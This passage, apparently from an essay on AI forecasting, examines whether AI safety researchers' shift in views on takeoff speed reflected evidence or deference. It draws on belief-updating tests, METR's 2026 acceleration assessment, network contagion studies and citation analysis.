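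Prelec's proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same assumptions and reason correctly. 75 people who disagree about base rates are unlikely to meet those conditions. A small prize also won't persuade someone to risk their job. The method can't help with people who defer without noticing, because they sincerely believe what they say. One of McLean's interviewees suspected that many people do this. But even without the scoring, comparing the predictions with the answers reveals pluralistic ignorance directly.

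Prelec and two colleagues later used the same comparison to look for correct answers. Many people wrongly say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most others to get it wrong, so "no" is more common than predicted, and it is the right answer. The method works because some people know something the others don't. Nobody has that sort of knowledge about takeoff, so if more people believed in fast takeoff than the field expected, that would show that the field had misjudged its own opinions, but not that the believers were right.

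## Whether beliefs moved when the evidence did

Nobody polled AI safety researchers about takeoff from year to year, but some of them left dated statements of their views. If evidence caused the shift, opinion should have changed after the evidence appeared, and in proportion to its strength. If researchers were following fashion, opinion should have changed when respected people changed sides, whether or not there was new evidence.

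### What came first

| Date | Argument or result | Statement of belief |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky debate takeoff | Hanson expects gradual progress, Yudkowsky a jump |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | Bostrom takes a jump seriously without committing himself to one |
| Summer 2017 | | Daniel often hears that something else has replaced the older view (recalled in 2020) |
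| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero teaches itself Go within days | Yudkowsky claims it as support |
| February 2018 | Christiano and AI Impacts argue against expecting a jump | Christiano writes that many in the field strongly disagree with him |
| 2020 | OpenAI researchers report smooth scaling trends | Garfinkel says belief in sudden progress has declined over three years |
| Late 2021 | Yudkowsky's full reply to Christiano appears | Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance |

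Technical results don't explain this order well. The scaling trends, the best evidence from machine learning for a gradual takeoff, came out after belief in a jump had already declined. The most striking result before Christiano's post was AlphaGo Zero, which seemed to favour a jump. No single result fits the timing, but many small ones may have changed opinion together, since researchers had by then watched neural networks improve for several years.

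Published arguments fit better, because Christiano still met strong disagreement in February 2018, so opinion probably had a long way to move after his post. Daniel's memory suggests that the shift started earlier, but he was looking back three years. Christiano described the disagreement at the time, so his remark deserves more weight. Both could be right if opinion moved first inside a few organisations.

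Separating the effect of arguments from the effect of endorsements is harder, because Christiano supplied both. But some of his colleagues probably knew what he thought before they knew why. Those who changed their views when they learned his conclusion were deferring to him, while those who did so only after reading his reasons were probably persuaded by them.

### Old arguments and late converts

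Garfinkel points out that somebody could have written "Takeoff speeds" in the mid-2000s, which makes the late shift look like fashion. If the arguments were good, why did it take people a decade to accept them?

A delay is weaker evidence of fashion than it looks. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and most biologists ignored them until 1900, but nobody concludes from this that genetics was a fad. Mendel's revival did come with new experiments, though, which the takeoff debate lacked. Researchers are busy, and examining an argument properly takes time. If each researcher has a 15% chance per year of studying the takeoff debate, and accepts the better argument as soon as they do, 44% of the field still won't have looked at it after five years, and 20% won't have after ten. Most people in AI safety also arrived after 2014, so for them the delay was much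 shorter than a decade.

Suppose a delay this long has a probability of 70% if people follow fashion and 50% if they respond to arguments. The likelihood ratio is then 1.4, so someone who started at even odds should become only 58% confident that people follow fashion. Stronger evidence for fashion would be someone who read Hanson's argument carefully in 2008, rejected it, and accepted the same argument in 2018 after her colleagues had. We don't know how common such people were.

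### How often a rational person changes her mind

How much people change their minds may be more revealing than when they do. One can check the size of the changes without knowing what the evidence was, using a test that the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021).

Let *p* be the probability that someone gives to an event. Her uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is a half and zero when she is certain. Her movement is the sum of the squares of her changes in *p*. For a rational forecaster,

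expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

This holds because a rational person can't expect her estimate to be higher tomorrow than it is today. If she did, she would raise it now. When her estimate changes from *p* to *p′*, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p′*). Since *p′* equals *p* on average, this difference averages zero at every step.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates this with two tosses of a fair coin. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16 either way. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. The average movement over the four equally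 likely outcomes is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

Now take two forecasters who both begin at 0.5 and end at 0.9. Each has reduced her uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.09, or by 0.16. The first gets there in ten even steps of 0.04, so her movement is 10 × 0.0016 = 0.016, a tenth of the reduction. The second goes from 0.5 to 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and finally 0.9. Her movement is

0.09 + 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.36 = 1.06

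This is more than six times the reduction. She seems to have treated each piece of news as decisive and then forgotten it.

But even her record doesn't prove much, because a rational person sometimes gets a misleading run of news. Augenblick and Rabin show with their simplest argument that a rational person who starts at 0.5 has at most a 5% chance of a movement above 5. They lower that threshold to 2.69, and to 2.07 with a harder proof, and simulations suggest that the true one is about 1.31. The second forecaster's movement is below all of these. No single record of very small movements can fail the test, so one needs many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin recommend the average version of the test only for data with a total movement of at least 3, which would take three records like the second forecaster's or nearly 190 like the first's.

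Augenblick and Rabin tried it on more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, and people whose beliefs moved too much on one event tended to do the same on others. A computer program's estimates of baseball teams' chances during games moved slightly too little. In a large sports betting market, movement and uncertainty reduction were almost equal after they removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

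Other people do much worse. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) found that Americans' expectations about their own wages moved more than five times as much as their uncertainty fell. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in experiments and market data, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. This could matter for AI, where new models and rumours provide weak evidence nearly every week.

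Too much movement suggests that people overreact to news or forget what they knew before, and too little suggests that they cling to their first opinion or underreact. A fashion that comes and goes would probably produce too much movement. But the test can't detect copying alone, because if one forecaster updates rationally and a hundred people repeat her numbers, all hundred will pass. The test also has to follow individuals rather than the field's average.

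### What the available forecasts allow

Hardly any suitable records exist for the years of the original shift. Christiano's stated chance of a fast takeoff rose from about 30% to between 40% and 50%, a movement of about 0.02. The test would work with 150 people who had records like his, but that is more than the 135 people Clarke and colleagues invited to their survey in 2020.

Forecasts about AI are much more common now, but most give a date, and dates can't replace probabilities in this test. Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational person could make any sequence of changes to their estimate of a quantity's expected value, if the possible values are spread widely enough. For example, in 2022, after DeepMind announced Gato, a single system that could perform many different tasks, the median date for AGI on the forecasting platform Metaculus moved about a decade closer. Many readers of LessWrong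 thought forecasters should already have expected something like Gato. A decade does look like an overreaction, but the test can't confirm that without the probabilities behind the median.

The best individual record may belong to Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. According to *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, most of the people who wrote the scenario thought 2027 or 2028 was the single most likely time for AGI when they published it, though their medians were later. Kokotajlo had put the chance of AGI by 2027 at about 50%. By August 2026 he was less confident, and gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means an AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep. In November he and his colleagues decided that it would probably arrive in 2027.

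Suppose we ignore the difference between AGI and a superhuman AI researcher, and assume that his probabilities for the end of 2027 were 50%, then 35%, then 60%. His movement is then 0.085, but his uncertainty fell by only 0.01. This looks irrational, but a rational person could easily have such a record, and running the test would take about 35 records like it.

Surveys of experts rarely repeat the questions that would show whether beliefs about takeoff speed have changed. METR's pilot survey, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, asked 18 people how likely AI progress was to become more than three times faster. METR could measure changes in their beliefs by asking them the same question again every few months.

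### Evidence that arrives a little at a time

In 2023, Christiano suggested using AI's revenue as evidence about takeoff. If takeoff is slow, AI should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before economic growth becomes explosive. If it is fast, AI might be earning anything from $10 million to $10 trillion a year when the explosion begins. Christiano spread the fast view's probability evenly over the six factors of ten in that range. He guessed that revenue would reach about $1 billion in 2023, which would rule out a third of the range and favour slow takeoff by 3 to 2. Revenue of $100 billion would rule out two-thirds and favour slow takeoff by 3 to 1.

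Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025, and at a rate of 8 times a year in the part of 2026 he looked at. At those rates, revenue of $1 billion in 2023 would grow to about $15 billion in 2025 and $120 billion in 2026. Someone who began with 2 to 1 odds in favour of slow takeoff should then be at about 6 to 1, or 86%.

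One critic answered that belief in a fast takeoff makes no prediction about ordinary AI products, just as the law of conservation of energy doesn't predict how quickly a radioactive element decays. Christiano replied that it must make some prediction, because if lesser AI transforms the economy first, the takeoff isn't fast. He is right, but he also conceded that all the evidence might come as AI revenue rises from $1 trillion to $10 trillion. A believer in fast takeoff who never expected AI revenue to stop at a few billion dollars has little reason to update yet.

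Evidence for a slow takeoff tends to arrive gradually, as years pass without an explosion, while evidence for a fast one would arrive all at once. Suppose someone begins with a 50% chance of slow takeoff, raises it a little each year, and would drop it to zero if a sudden takeoff began. If she is rational, she has a 5 in 9 chance of reaching 90%, since 5/9 × 90% is 50%. So the forecaster who moved from 0.5 to 0.9 in ten even steps needn't have been stubborn. Rational people would drift slowly towards expecting a slow takeoff in most worlds where nothing sudden has happened yet, including some where a sudden takeoff is about to begin.

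### The speed-up of 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, by then on METR's staff, predicted how long a programming task AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Her median was 24 hours. Less than two months later, METR estimated about 12 hours for one new model, with a range from 5 to 66, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, concluded that her forecast was much too low. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the safety organisation Redwood Research, reports a similar mistake. Its author had expected AI to handle programming tasks about 4 times longer than those in METR's tests if the results were easy to check, but found a factor of about 20.

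These are better signs that evidence changed people's views than most of what survives from 2016 to 2021, because people wrote down a numerical forecast, saw that it was wrong and said so. But they concern AI's abilities, not whether AI was speeding up its own development.

The evidence on that question was still mixed in September. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Anthropic had said in its August risk report that its models did not yet let it make two years of progress in one. The company's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling either, though *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Tom Cunningham, who had written about the economics of self-improvement for METR in July, concluded with colleagues that the feedback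 loops were "not currently strong enough". At the end of the month, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) made the sceptical case to a wider audience.

Newer evidence came on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that they were confident faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It also reports that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training.

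The estimate is less certain than "twice as fast" suggests. Progress had sped up 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR had stronger evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR's staff found most informative.

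OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also suggests that AI is speeding up research, but it doesn't show that the pace has doubled. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed by themselves rose from 23% to 46%. The agents were better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at launching them (35%), and OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work.

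Doubling the overall pace of progress would require researchers to get far more than twice as much done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that capabilities depend on computing power as well as algorithms, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to get 4 to 9 times as much done. Cotra raises this to roughly 10, because good ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. In informal polls, Anthropic employees reported speed-ups of up to 12 times, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

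### A revision of three years

In August, the AI Futures Project had said that its forecasts had barely changed. Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Eli Lifland's median forecast had been about 2030. They called METR's report the biggest reason for the change. They calculated that it implied a 1.7-fold speed-up in AI progress. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

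We can use that 4% to check roughly whether they moved too far. Suppose someone in August thought the superhuman researcher had a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Out of 1,000 possible futures, it arrives by then in 200, and a speed-up of at least 1.7 times occurs in 40. Suppose 22 of those 40 are among the 200. If she learns that the speed-up is real, she should raise her 20% to 22/40, or 55%. Apart from the 4%, these figures are invented, but they show that a large revision could be rational.

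Suppose that an assessment like METR's would wrongly find such a speed-up in another 30 of the 1,000 futures, 6 of which are among the 200. She would then see the same report in 70 futures, and the superhuman researcher arrives by the end of 2027 in 28 of them, so she should move only to 40%. A 3% error rate matters this much only because the result itself was so unlikely. Even 3% seems optimistic, given that most of the evidence is redacted and the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9. The AI Futures Project moved in the right direction but perhaps somewhat too far, unless its other evidence justified the larger move.

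In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz complains instead that people changed their views too late. Anthropic had already published an estimate of at least 1.5 times, and then 1.7 times for its Haiku 5.5 model, so METR's 1.9 added little. He asks why anyone needed METR to confirm what the companies had been saying, though he also worries that some people are now overreacting.

It made sense to wait for METR, because a company that says its AI is speeding up research may be trying to impress investors, so its claim is weaker evidence than the same claim from an outsider who has seen the data. METR had also been willing to criticise Anthropic, finding in May that an earlier Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). And a finding of substantial acceleration is more convincing when it comes from investigators who did not expect it. According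 to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected it, while Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

But this means most people who changed their minds in November were responding to METR's judgment as much as to evidence they could examine. Cotra hadn't seen the unredacted report either. The number of people who revised their forecasts therefore adds very little evidence beyond METR's judgment.

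The report's timing suggests another explanation. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that it appeared about two weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A dramatic speed-up would help sell them. But METR took no payment from Anthropic, and the AI Futures Project responded by calling for a pause in development, which would hardly benefit shareholders. The share sale may help explain why Anthropic wanted an assessment that autumn, but not why critics of the company found the result convincing.

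We also hear mostly from people who changed their views. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) took its most alarming quotations from some of the most worried people in the field, and reported that even in this community the consensus still put the most extreme risks a few years away. One sceptic of an intelligence explosion wrote that METR's report "is missing too much". Someone who reads the report and keeps the same forecast has little reason to post about it, so the average researcher's views probably changed less than the headlines suggest.

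### Dates and speeds

Lifland revised a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Someone can move that forecast from 2030 to 2027 and still expect the takeoff afterwards to last just as long, so a shift toward shorter timelines doesn't show that people have returned to expecting a fast takeoff.

METR's finding is also evidence about takeoff speed, but it supports both sides. AI now seems to speed up research while people still direct it, which fits Christiano's prediction that mediocre self-improvement would come before impressive self-improvement. However, Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. World output would then have no time to double over four years before superintelligence arrived. If superintelligence then doubled it within a single year, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's economic test. It could still count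 as slow in the sense that years of visibly powerful AI came first.

Christiano has become much more alarmed too. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of somebody overthrowing the government. Finding out whether he has also changed his mind about takeoff speed would require asking him to re-estimate the probability he gave in 2018, using the same definition.

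## Whether researchers judged independently

Researchers who work together often hold similar views of takeoff. One may have persuaded the others (influence), or they may have become colleagues because they already thought alike (homophily). Or they may all have seen the same AI system or read the same paper. The sociologist Max Weber illustrated this third cause with people in a street who all put up their umbrellas at about the same time because it has started to rain, not because they are copying each other.

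Goldman argued that people who copied a colleague add nothing to the colleague's judgment, so an outsider would like to know why researchers agree. Their agreement doesn't reveal the cause, because copying, homophily and shared surroundings all produce it. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls homophily and shared surroundings nearly ubiquitous in research on how behaviour spreads through networks, and especially hard to deal with.

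### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski studied a basic version of this difficulty. In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993), he asked whether someone who observes how people behave can infer that a group's average behaviour influences its members. He called this the reflection problem, and in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006) he explains the name by imagining someone who sees a person and a mirror image move at almost the same moment. The image might be making the person move, the person might be making the image move, or both might be responding to something else. The observer needs to know something about optics to tell which, and watching for longer won't be enough.

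A simplified version of the model in Manski's 1991 working paper shows why more data may not help. Let each person's belief in slow takeoff be

*d* + *b* × (average belief in the person's office)

where *d* is what the person's own experience contributes and *b* is the strength of influence. Averaging over the office gives an average belief of (average *d*)/(1 − *b*).

Suppose everyone in one office has trained neural networks and nobody in a second office has. The average belief is 80% in the first and 40% in the second. If *b* is 0, experience adds 40 percentage points and colleagues have no effect on each other. If *b* is 0.5, experience adds only 20 points, and colleagues' influence on each other doubles the difference to 40. Both versions predict the same answers, so surveying more such people wouldn't help us choose between them.

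We could learn more if each office had people with and without the experience, in different proportions. If people without it believed in slow takeoff more often in the office where a larger share of colleagues had it, that would suggest influence, as long as the offices didn't differ in some other way that affects belief. We would also need to know whose opinions people care about. In AI safety that could be the office, the city, or a few admired writers, and Manski proved that we can't tell which from data on behaviour alone.

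### Friends on a bridge

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) considers what happens when we do know who is friends with whom. It starts from the question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might jump because Joey's example inspired him. But they might also have become friends through a shared love of roller coasters, and the same taste for thrills might lead both of them to jump. Or they might both jump because the bridge is collapsing under them, as the Tacoma Narrows Bridge did in November 1940.

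The roller-coaster case is the hardest, because researchers may never observe the taste for thrills. In the takeoff debate, the hidden trait might be a distaste for dramatic stories. Imagine that half of researchers have it and make friends only with each other. Those who have it come to expect a slow takeoff with probability 0.8, and everyone else with probability 0.2. If Joey has come to expect a slow takeoff, he probably has the trait, so Ian probably has it too, and Ian's chance of reaching the same view is

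0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

If Joey has not converted, Ian's chance of converting is 32%. Joey's conversion seems to double that chance, although neither has influenced the other. The same is true if Joey converted a year earlier.

Shalizi and Thomas prove that, in general, observational data can't separate influence from homophily without strong assumptions if a hidden trait affects both who becomes friends and what they later do. Some researchers had hoped to get around this with one-sided friendships, where Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian. If Joey's behaviour predicts Ian's better than Ian's predicts Joey's, that looks like influence. Shalizi and Thomas simulated networks of 400 people who had no influence on each other, and about 77% of their 5,000 runs still showed this asymmetry.

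The reverse mistake, taking the result of copying for the effect of a trait, is also possible. In another of their simulations, people with the same fixed trait tend to be connected. Everyone starts with an opinion chosen by a coin toss, then copies their neighbours at random. After a while one opinion becomes more common among people with the trait, although the trait has no effect on opinion. The association can later reverse.

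This weakens a test drawn from Kuhn's account, of whether people who learned about AI from trained networks are more likely to expect a slow takeoff. They might expect one more often only because they talk mostly to each other and that view happened to spread among them first.

One partial remedy is to measure the trait. Another is to compare Joey with someone just as similar to Ian who can't have influenced him, such as Kim, who joined the same team two years later. If Ian's view in 2018 resembled Kim's at the time as much as it resembled Joey's, homophily would be enough to explain the resemblance. This comparison would require dated statements from people before they joined the field, and very few exist.

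### The doctors and the salesmen

A study of doctors shows how easily researchers can mistake shared exposure for influence. In the mid-1950s, the sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied how the antibiotic tetracycline spread in four small cities in Illinois. Interviewers asked 228 doctors which colleagues they discussed medicine with and whose advice they sought. Prescription records for 125 of them showed whether and when each had started using the drug. Their book *Medical Innovation* (1966) concluded that the drug had spread largely through contact between doctors, and it became a standard example of social contagion.

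Later researchers reanalysed the data many times. *Social Contagion and Innovation* (Burt, 1987) concluded that contagion was not the dominant factor. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) argued that all the earlier analyses had left out the drug companies.

Lederle, the first company to sell tetracycline, budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year, or about two a week. Its salesmen visited doctors too, and one recalled that "we swamped them". Doctors also had little need of a colleague's opinion, because tetracycline resembled drugs they already used and they could soon see whether it worked. When interviewers asked what had first influenced them, 57% credited a salesman and only 7% a colleague, though 20% credited colleagues with the most influence. (The study had itself begun as research for Pfizer, another drug company,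 on whether its advertising worked.)

Van den Bulte and Lilien estimated each doctor's chance of starting to prescribe tetracycline in a given month from the doctor's age, reading habits and other characteristics, and from how many of the doctor's contacts already prescribed it. They measured this exposure in four ways, and all four showed statistically significant contagion. The most exposed doctors had two to three times the odds of starting that unexposed doctors had. When they added the number of pages of tetracycline advertising in three medical magazines to the model, contagion was no longer statistically significant on any measure. Lederle's advertising was significant at conventional levels on three measures and nearly so on the fourth.

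Van den Bulte and Lilien did not prove that there was no contagion, and they accept that they could have missed subtle contagion. One of their four estimates still implied about 70% higher odds for the most exposed doctors, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. The advertising figures also vary by month but not by doctor, and Lederle's advertising and the number of prescribers both grew over much of the period, so their effects are hard to separate. Another model of the same data, which gives each city and month its own baseline, does find an effect of doctors' networks. Van den Bulte and Lilien's criticism of the original study is still valid, because that study's evidence for contagion depended on ignoring advertising that had reached all the doctors at once.

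Contagion is easier to find for a riskier drug. *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente, 2011) studied a treatment for a chronic, potentially fatal viral infection. Doctors couldn't quickly see whether the treatment worked, and experts disagreed about the best option. The study found contagion even after accounting for salesmen's visits to individual doctors. Heavy prescribers of the drug influenced their colleagues more than light prescribers did.

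### One result, many converts

A striking AI result can have the same effect as Lederle's campaign. Almost everyone in AI safety heard about AlphaGo Zero in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022 within days of their announcement. If each researcher independently has a 30% chance of changing their forecast after such a result, someone with five close colleagues still has an 83% chance of seeing at least one of them change theirs. A historian who left out the result would find the changes clustered in time and might conclude that the researchers had persuaded one another.

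To correct for this, one could look only at forecast changes in the weeks after a single result, and check whether people were more likely to change their forecasts if their colleagues already had. This is harder when the news is someone's judgment, like METR's report of November 2026, because people who respond to it are both reacting to the same news and deferring to METR.

Shared exposure explains the return of the intelligence explosion idea after 2023 better than the earlier shift, because no single AI result fits the earlier shift's dates. Judging takeoff speed is also more like judging the drug Iyengar and colleagues studied than judging tetracycline, because the question is difficult and nobody gets quick feedback. That is a reason to expect that researchers influenced one another, though it doesn't show how much.

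### How many judges is a field worth?

Even without knowing why researchers agree, we can ask how much their agreement is worth. Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*. If *s*² is the variance of one person's error, the variance of the error in their average is

(*s*²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

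The average of *m* independent estimates would have a variance of *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

The August 2020 survey had 75 respondents. With a correlation of 0.3, *m* is 75/23.2, or about 3. Doubling the group to 150 would barely raise *m*, which can never exceed 1/*r*, or 3.3. With a correlation of 0.05, the 75 people would be equivalent to about 16 independent judges. So even a fairly weak tendency to make the same mistakes removes most of the benefit of having many judges.

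The *r* in this formula is the correlation between people's errors, which we can't infer from how much they agree. If 75 people each hang an accurate thermometer outside the same window, their readings will be almost identical and will rise and fall together because the thermometers are all tracking the temperature, but their small errors may be unrelated. If everyone instead reads one thermometer that is three degrees too high, they will also agree, but they will share an error.

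The same is true of yes-or-no questions. Two people who are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will agree 82% of the time. Two people who are each right only 60% of the time will agree just as often if one copies the other on about five questions in eight. Someone who saw only their answers to questions like takeoff speed, where nobody can yet check who is right, couldn't tell the two pairs apart.

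Nobody has measured *r* for AI safety. Measuring it would require many forecasts from the same people on questions that have since been settled, to see whether those people tended to be wrong in the same direction. Forecasts of AI's programming abilities or its results in mathematics competitions could be used. But two people could make unrelated mistakes about these and still share a mistaken assumption about takeoff, so the correlation for takeoff could be higher.

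### What citations can reveal

Another approach is to study citations. In 2010, the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman published a method for detecting when scientists reach consensus, without needing an expert to judge who is right. They took the papers on a disputed question, linked each paper to those it cited, and measured how far the network divided into separate camps. As consensus formed on questions such as whether smoking causes cancer and whether coffee does, these divisions mattered less to the network's structure.

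Modularity is the usual measure of such divisions. In its basic form, it is the share of links that fall within camps minus the share expected if links formed regardless of camp. If two equally large camps contain all the papers and 90% of links stay within a camp, modularity is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If only 60% do, modularity is 0.1, and the camps cite each other two-thirds as often as they cite themselves.

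But modularity also falls if one side stops writing. If two camps never cite each other and each have half the links, modularity is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If one camp shrinks until it has 5% of the links, modularity drops to 1 − (0.95² + 0.05²), or about 0.1, even though the camps still never cite each other. Kokotajlo's "win by default" would have this effect, so a low score for the takeoff debate could reflect one side having stopped writing rather than the two sides agreeing.

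In 2009, the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced 675 citations among 242 papers to find out how a poorly supported claim can become accepted. The claim was that a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. Of the citations to the original experiments, 94% went to papers that supported the claim and 6% to papers that weakened or contradicted it. Many later papers repeated the claim without adding any data, and some cited a hypothesis as though it were an established fact. As a result, a lot of the claim's apparent support led back to a few experiments.

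One could look for the same pattern in forum posts by checking whether posts that rely on "Takeoff speeds" mention the case against it, and whether they add arguments of their own or link to the post as if it had settled the matter. One could also check whether summaries of Christiano's view leave out his one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff. Those that do would be presenting a hedged estimate as fact, as some of the papers Greenberg studied did.

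These methods don't transfer perfectly. Scientists are supposed to cite relevant earlier work, but forum writers can link to whatever they like, and they often link to a post to attack it or continue a conversation. Much of the argument about takeoff also took place in private documents. Greenberg could compare the claim with experiments, but most posts about takeoff contain arguments rather than data, so anyone studying them has to judge which opposing arguments deserved a mention. Selective linking would show that readers saw only part of the debate, but not that the part they saw was wrong.

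### Asking people outside the field

AI researchers outside the safety field are a useful comparison group because they see the same technical results, but most have had less contact with AI safety's forums, offices and leading figures. If safety researchers changed their minds because of results in machine learning, other AI researchers should have changed theirs too.

AI Impacts has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at the main machine learning conferences. It asked some of them about a version of the intelligence-explosion argument: if AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, roughly half of respondents gave this argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. AI Impacts also asked how likely a dramatic speed-up was within two years of AI that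 outperforms humans at every task. The median answer was 20% in both 2016 and 2022. (Another of its surveys came out in September 2026, but answers from after ChatGPT bear mainly on the later return of the intelligence explosion.)

So other AI researchers' views of explosive growth seem to have changed little while AI safety moved towards slow takeoff. This counts slightly against the idea that technical results caused the shift, since both groups saw those results. It doesn't help us choose between persuasion and imitation, because most researchers outside AI safety had probably not read Christiano's post and had no reason to copy him. The surveys also asked what happens after AI reaches human level, while much of the case for slow takeoff concerned the years before that, so someone could have adopted Christiano's view without changing either answer.

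Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked at how much outsiders know about safety arguments. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies, mostly from academics. Respondents fell into two clusters, those who see AI as a tool people can control and those who see it as an agent people may not be able to control. Academics averaged 2.9 and safety researchers 1.3 on a five-point scale of agreement with the claim that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly. None of his nine statements was about takeoff speed.

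Field also found that 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on, or knew only the name. (His abstract says 21% had heard of it, which doesn't fit the 63%.) The least worried respondents knew the least about such ideas, so he suggests that safety researchers explain their concepts better. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, and a single survey can't show whether the worry or the reading came first.

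Outsiders who don't know the arguments may judge independently, but their guesses contain little information about takeoff. We can't learn much about insiders from Field's sample either, because it included only about ten safety researchers, most of whom came through the same fellowship in Cambridge, where he also worked.

### Admitting deference

Some people in the field have said outright that they deferred. In *The problem of graceful deference*, a 2025 LessWrong post, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen writes that if asked in 2016 why he was working on decision theory, he would have given a long argument about understanding what kinds of AI agents are possible. He now wishes he had said that he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was, and because it seemed interesting and he knew some mathematics. He adds that the long argument was also true. He could therefore have answered a survey about his reasons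 sincerely and still left out the main cause.

Benson-Tilsen thinks that deference led the field to put too much into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerous AI. He also thinks the recent consensus that AGI is less than a decade away is partly unreal, since many people hold that view mainly because others seem to. He accepts that nobody can become an expert on everything, so he proposes that people defer where they must but say whom they are deferring to. Critics could then respond to what Yudkowsky, for example, thinks rather than what "everyone" thinks, and check whether he really thinks it.

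Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the forum, objected in the comments that people planning careers in AI risk could have studied the main strategic questions for themselves. He thought some of Yudkowsky's mistakes had been obvious at the time, and partly blamed Yudkowsky's very confident style for the deference. Benson-Tilsen replied that each of these questions could take a career to master, and that he had long urged newcomers to defer less.

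A new researcher can't investigate everything, but takeoff speed was central enough that more people could have studied it in depth. Even when researchers don't study a question themselves, it helps if they say whose judgment they are relying on. If 50 of 75 researchers said they were relying on Christiano, 15 said they were relying on Yudkowsky, and 10 said they had worked through the question themselves, outsiders would know that there were at most 12 separate judgments. They might also discover that two researchers were relying on each other.

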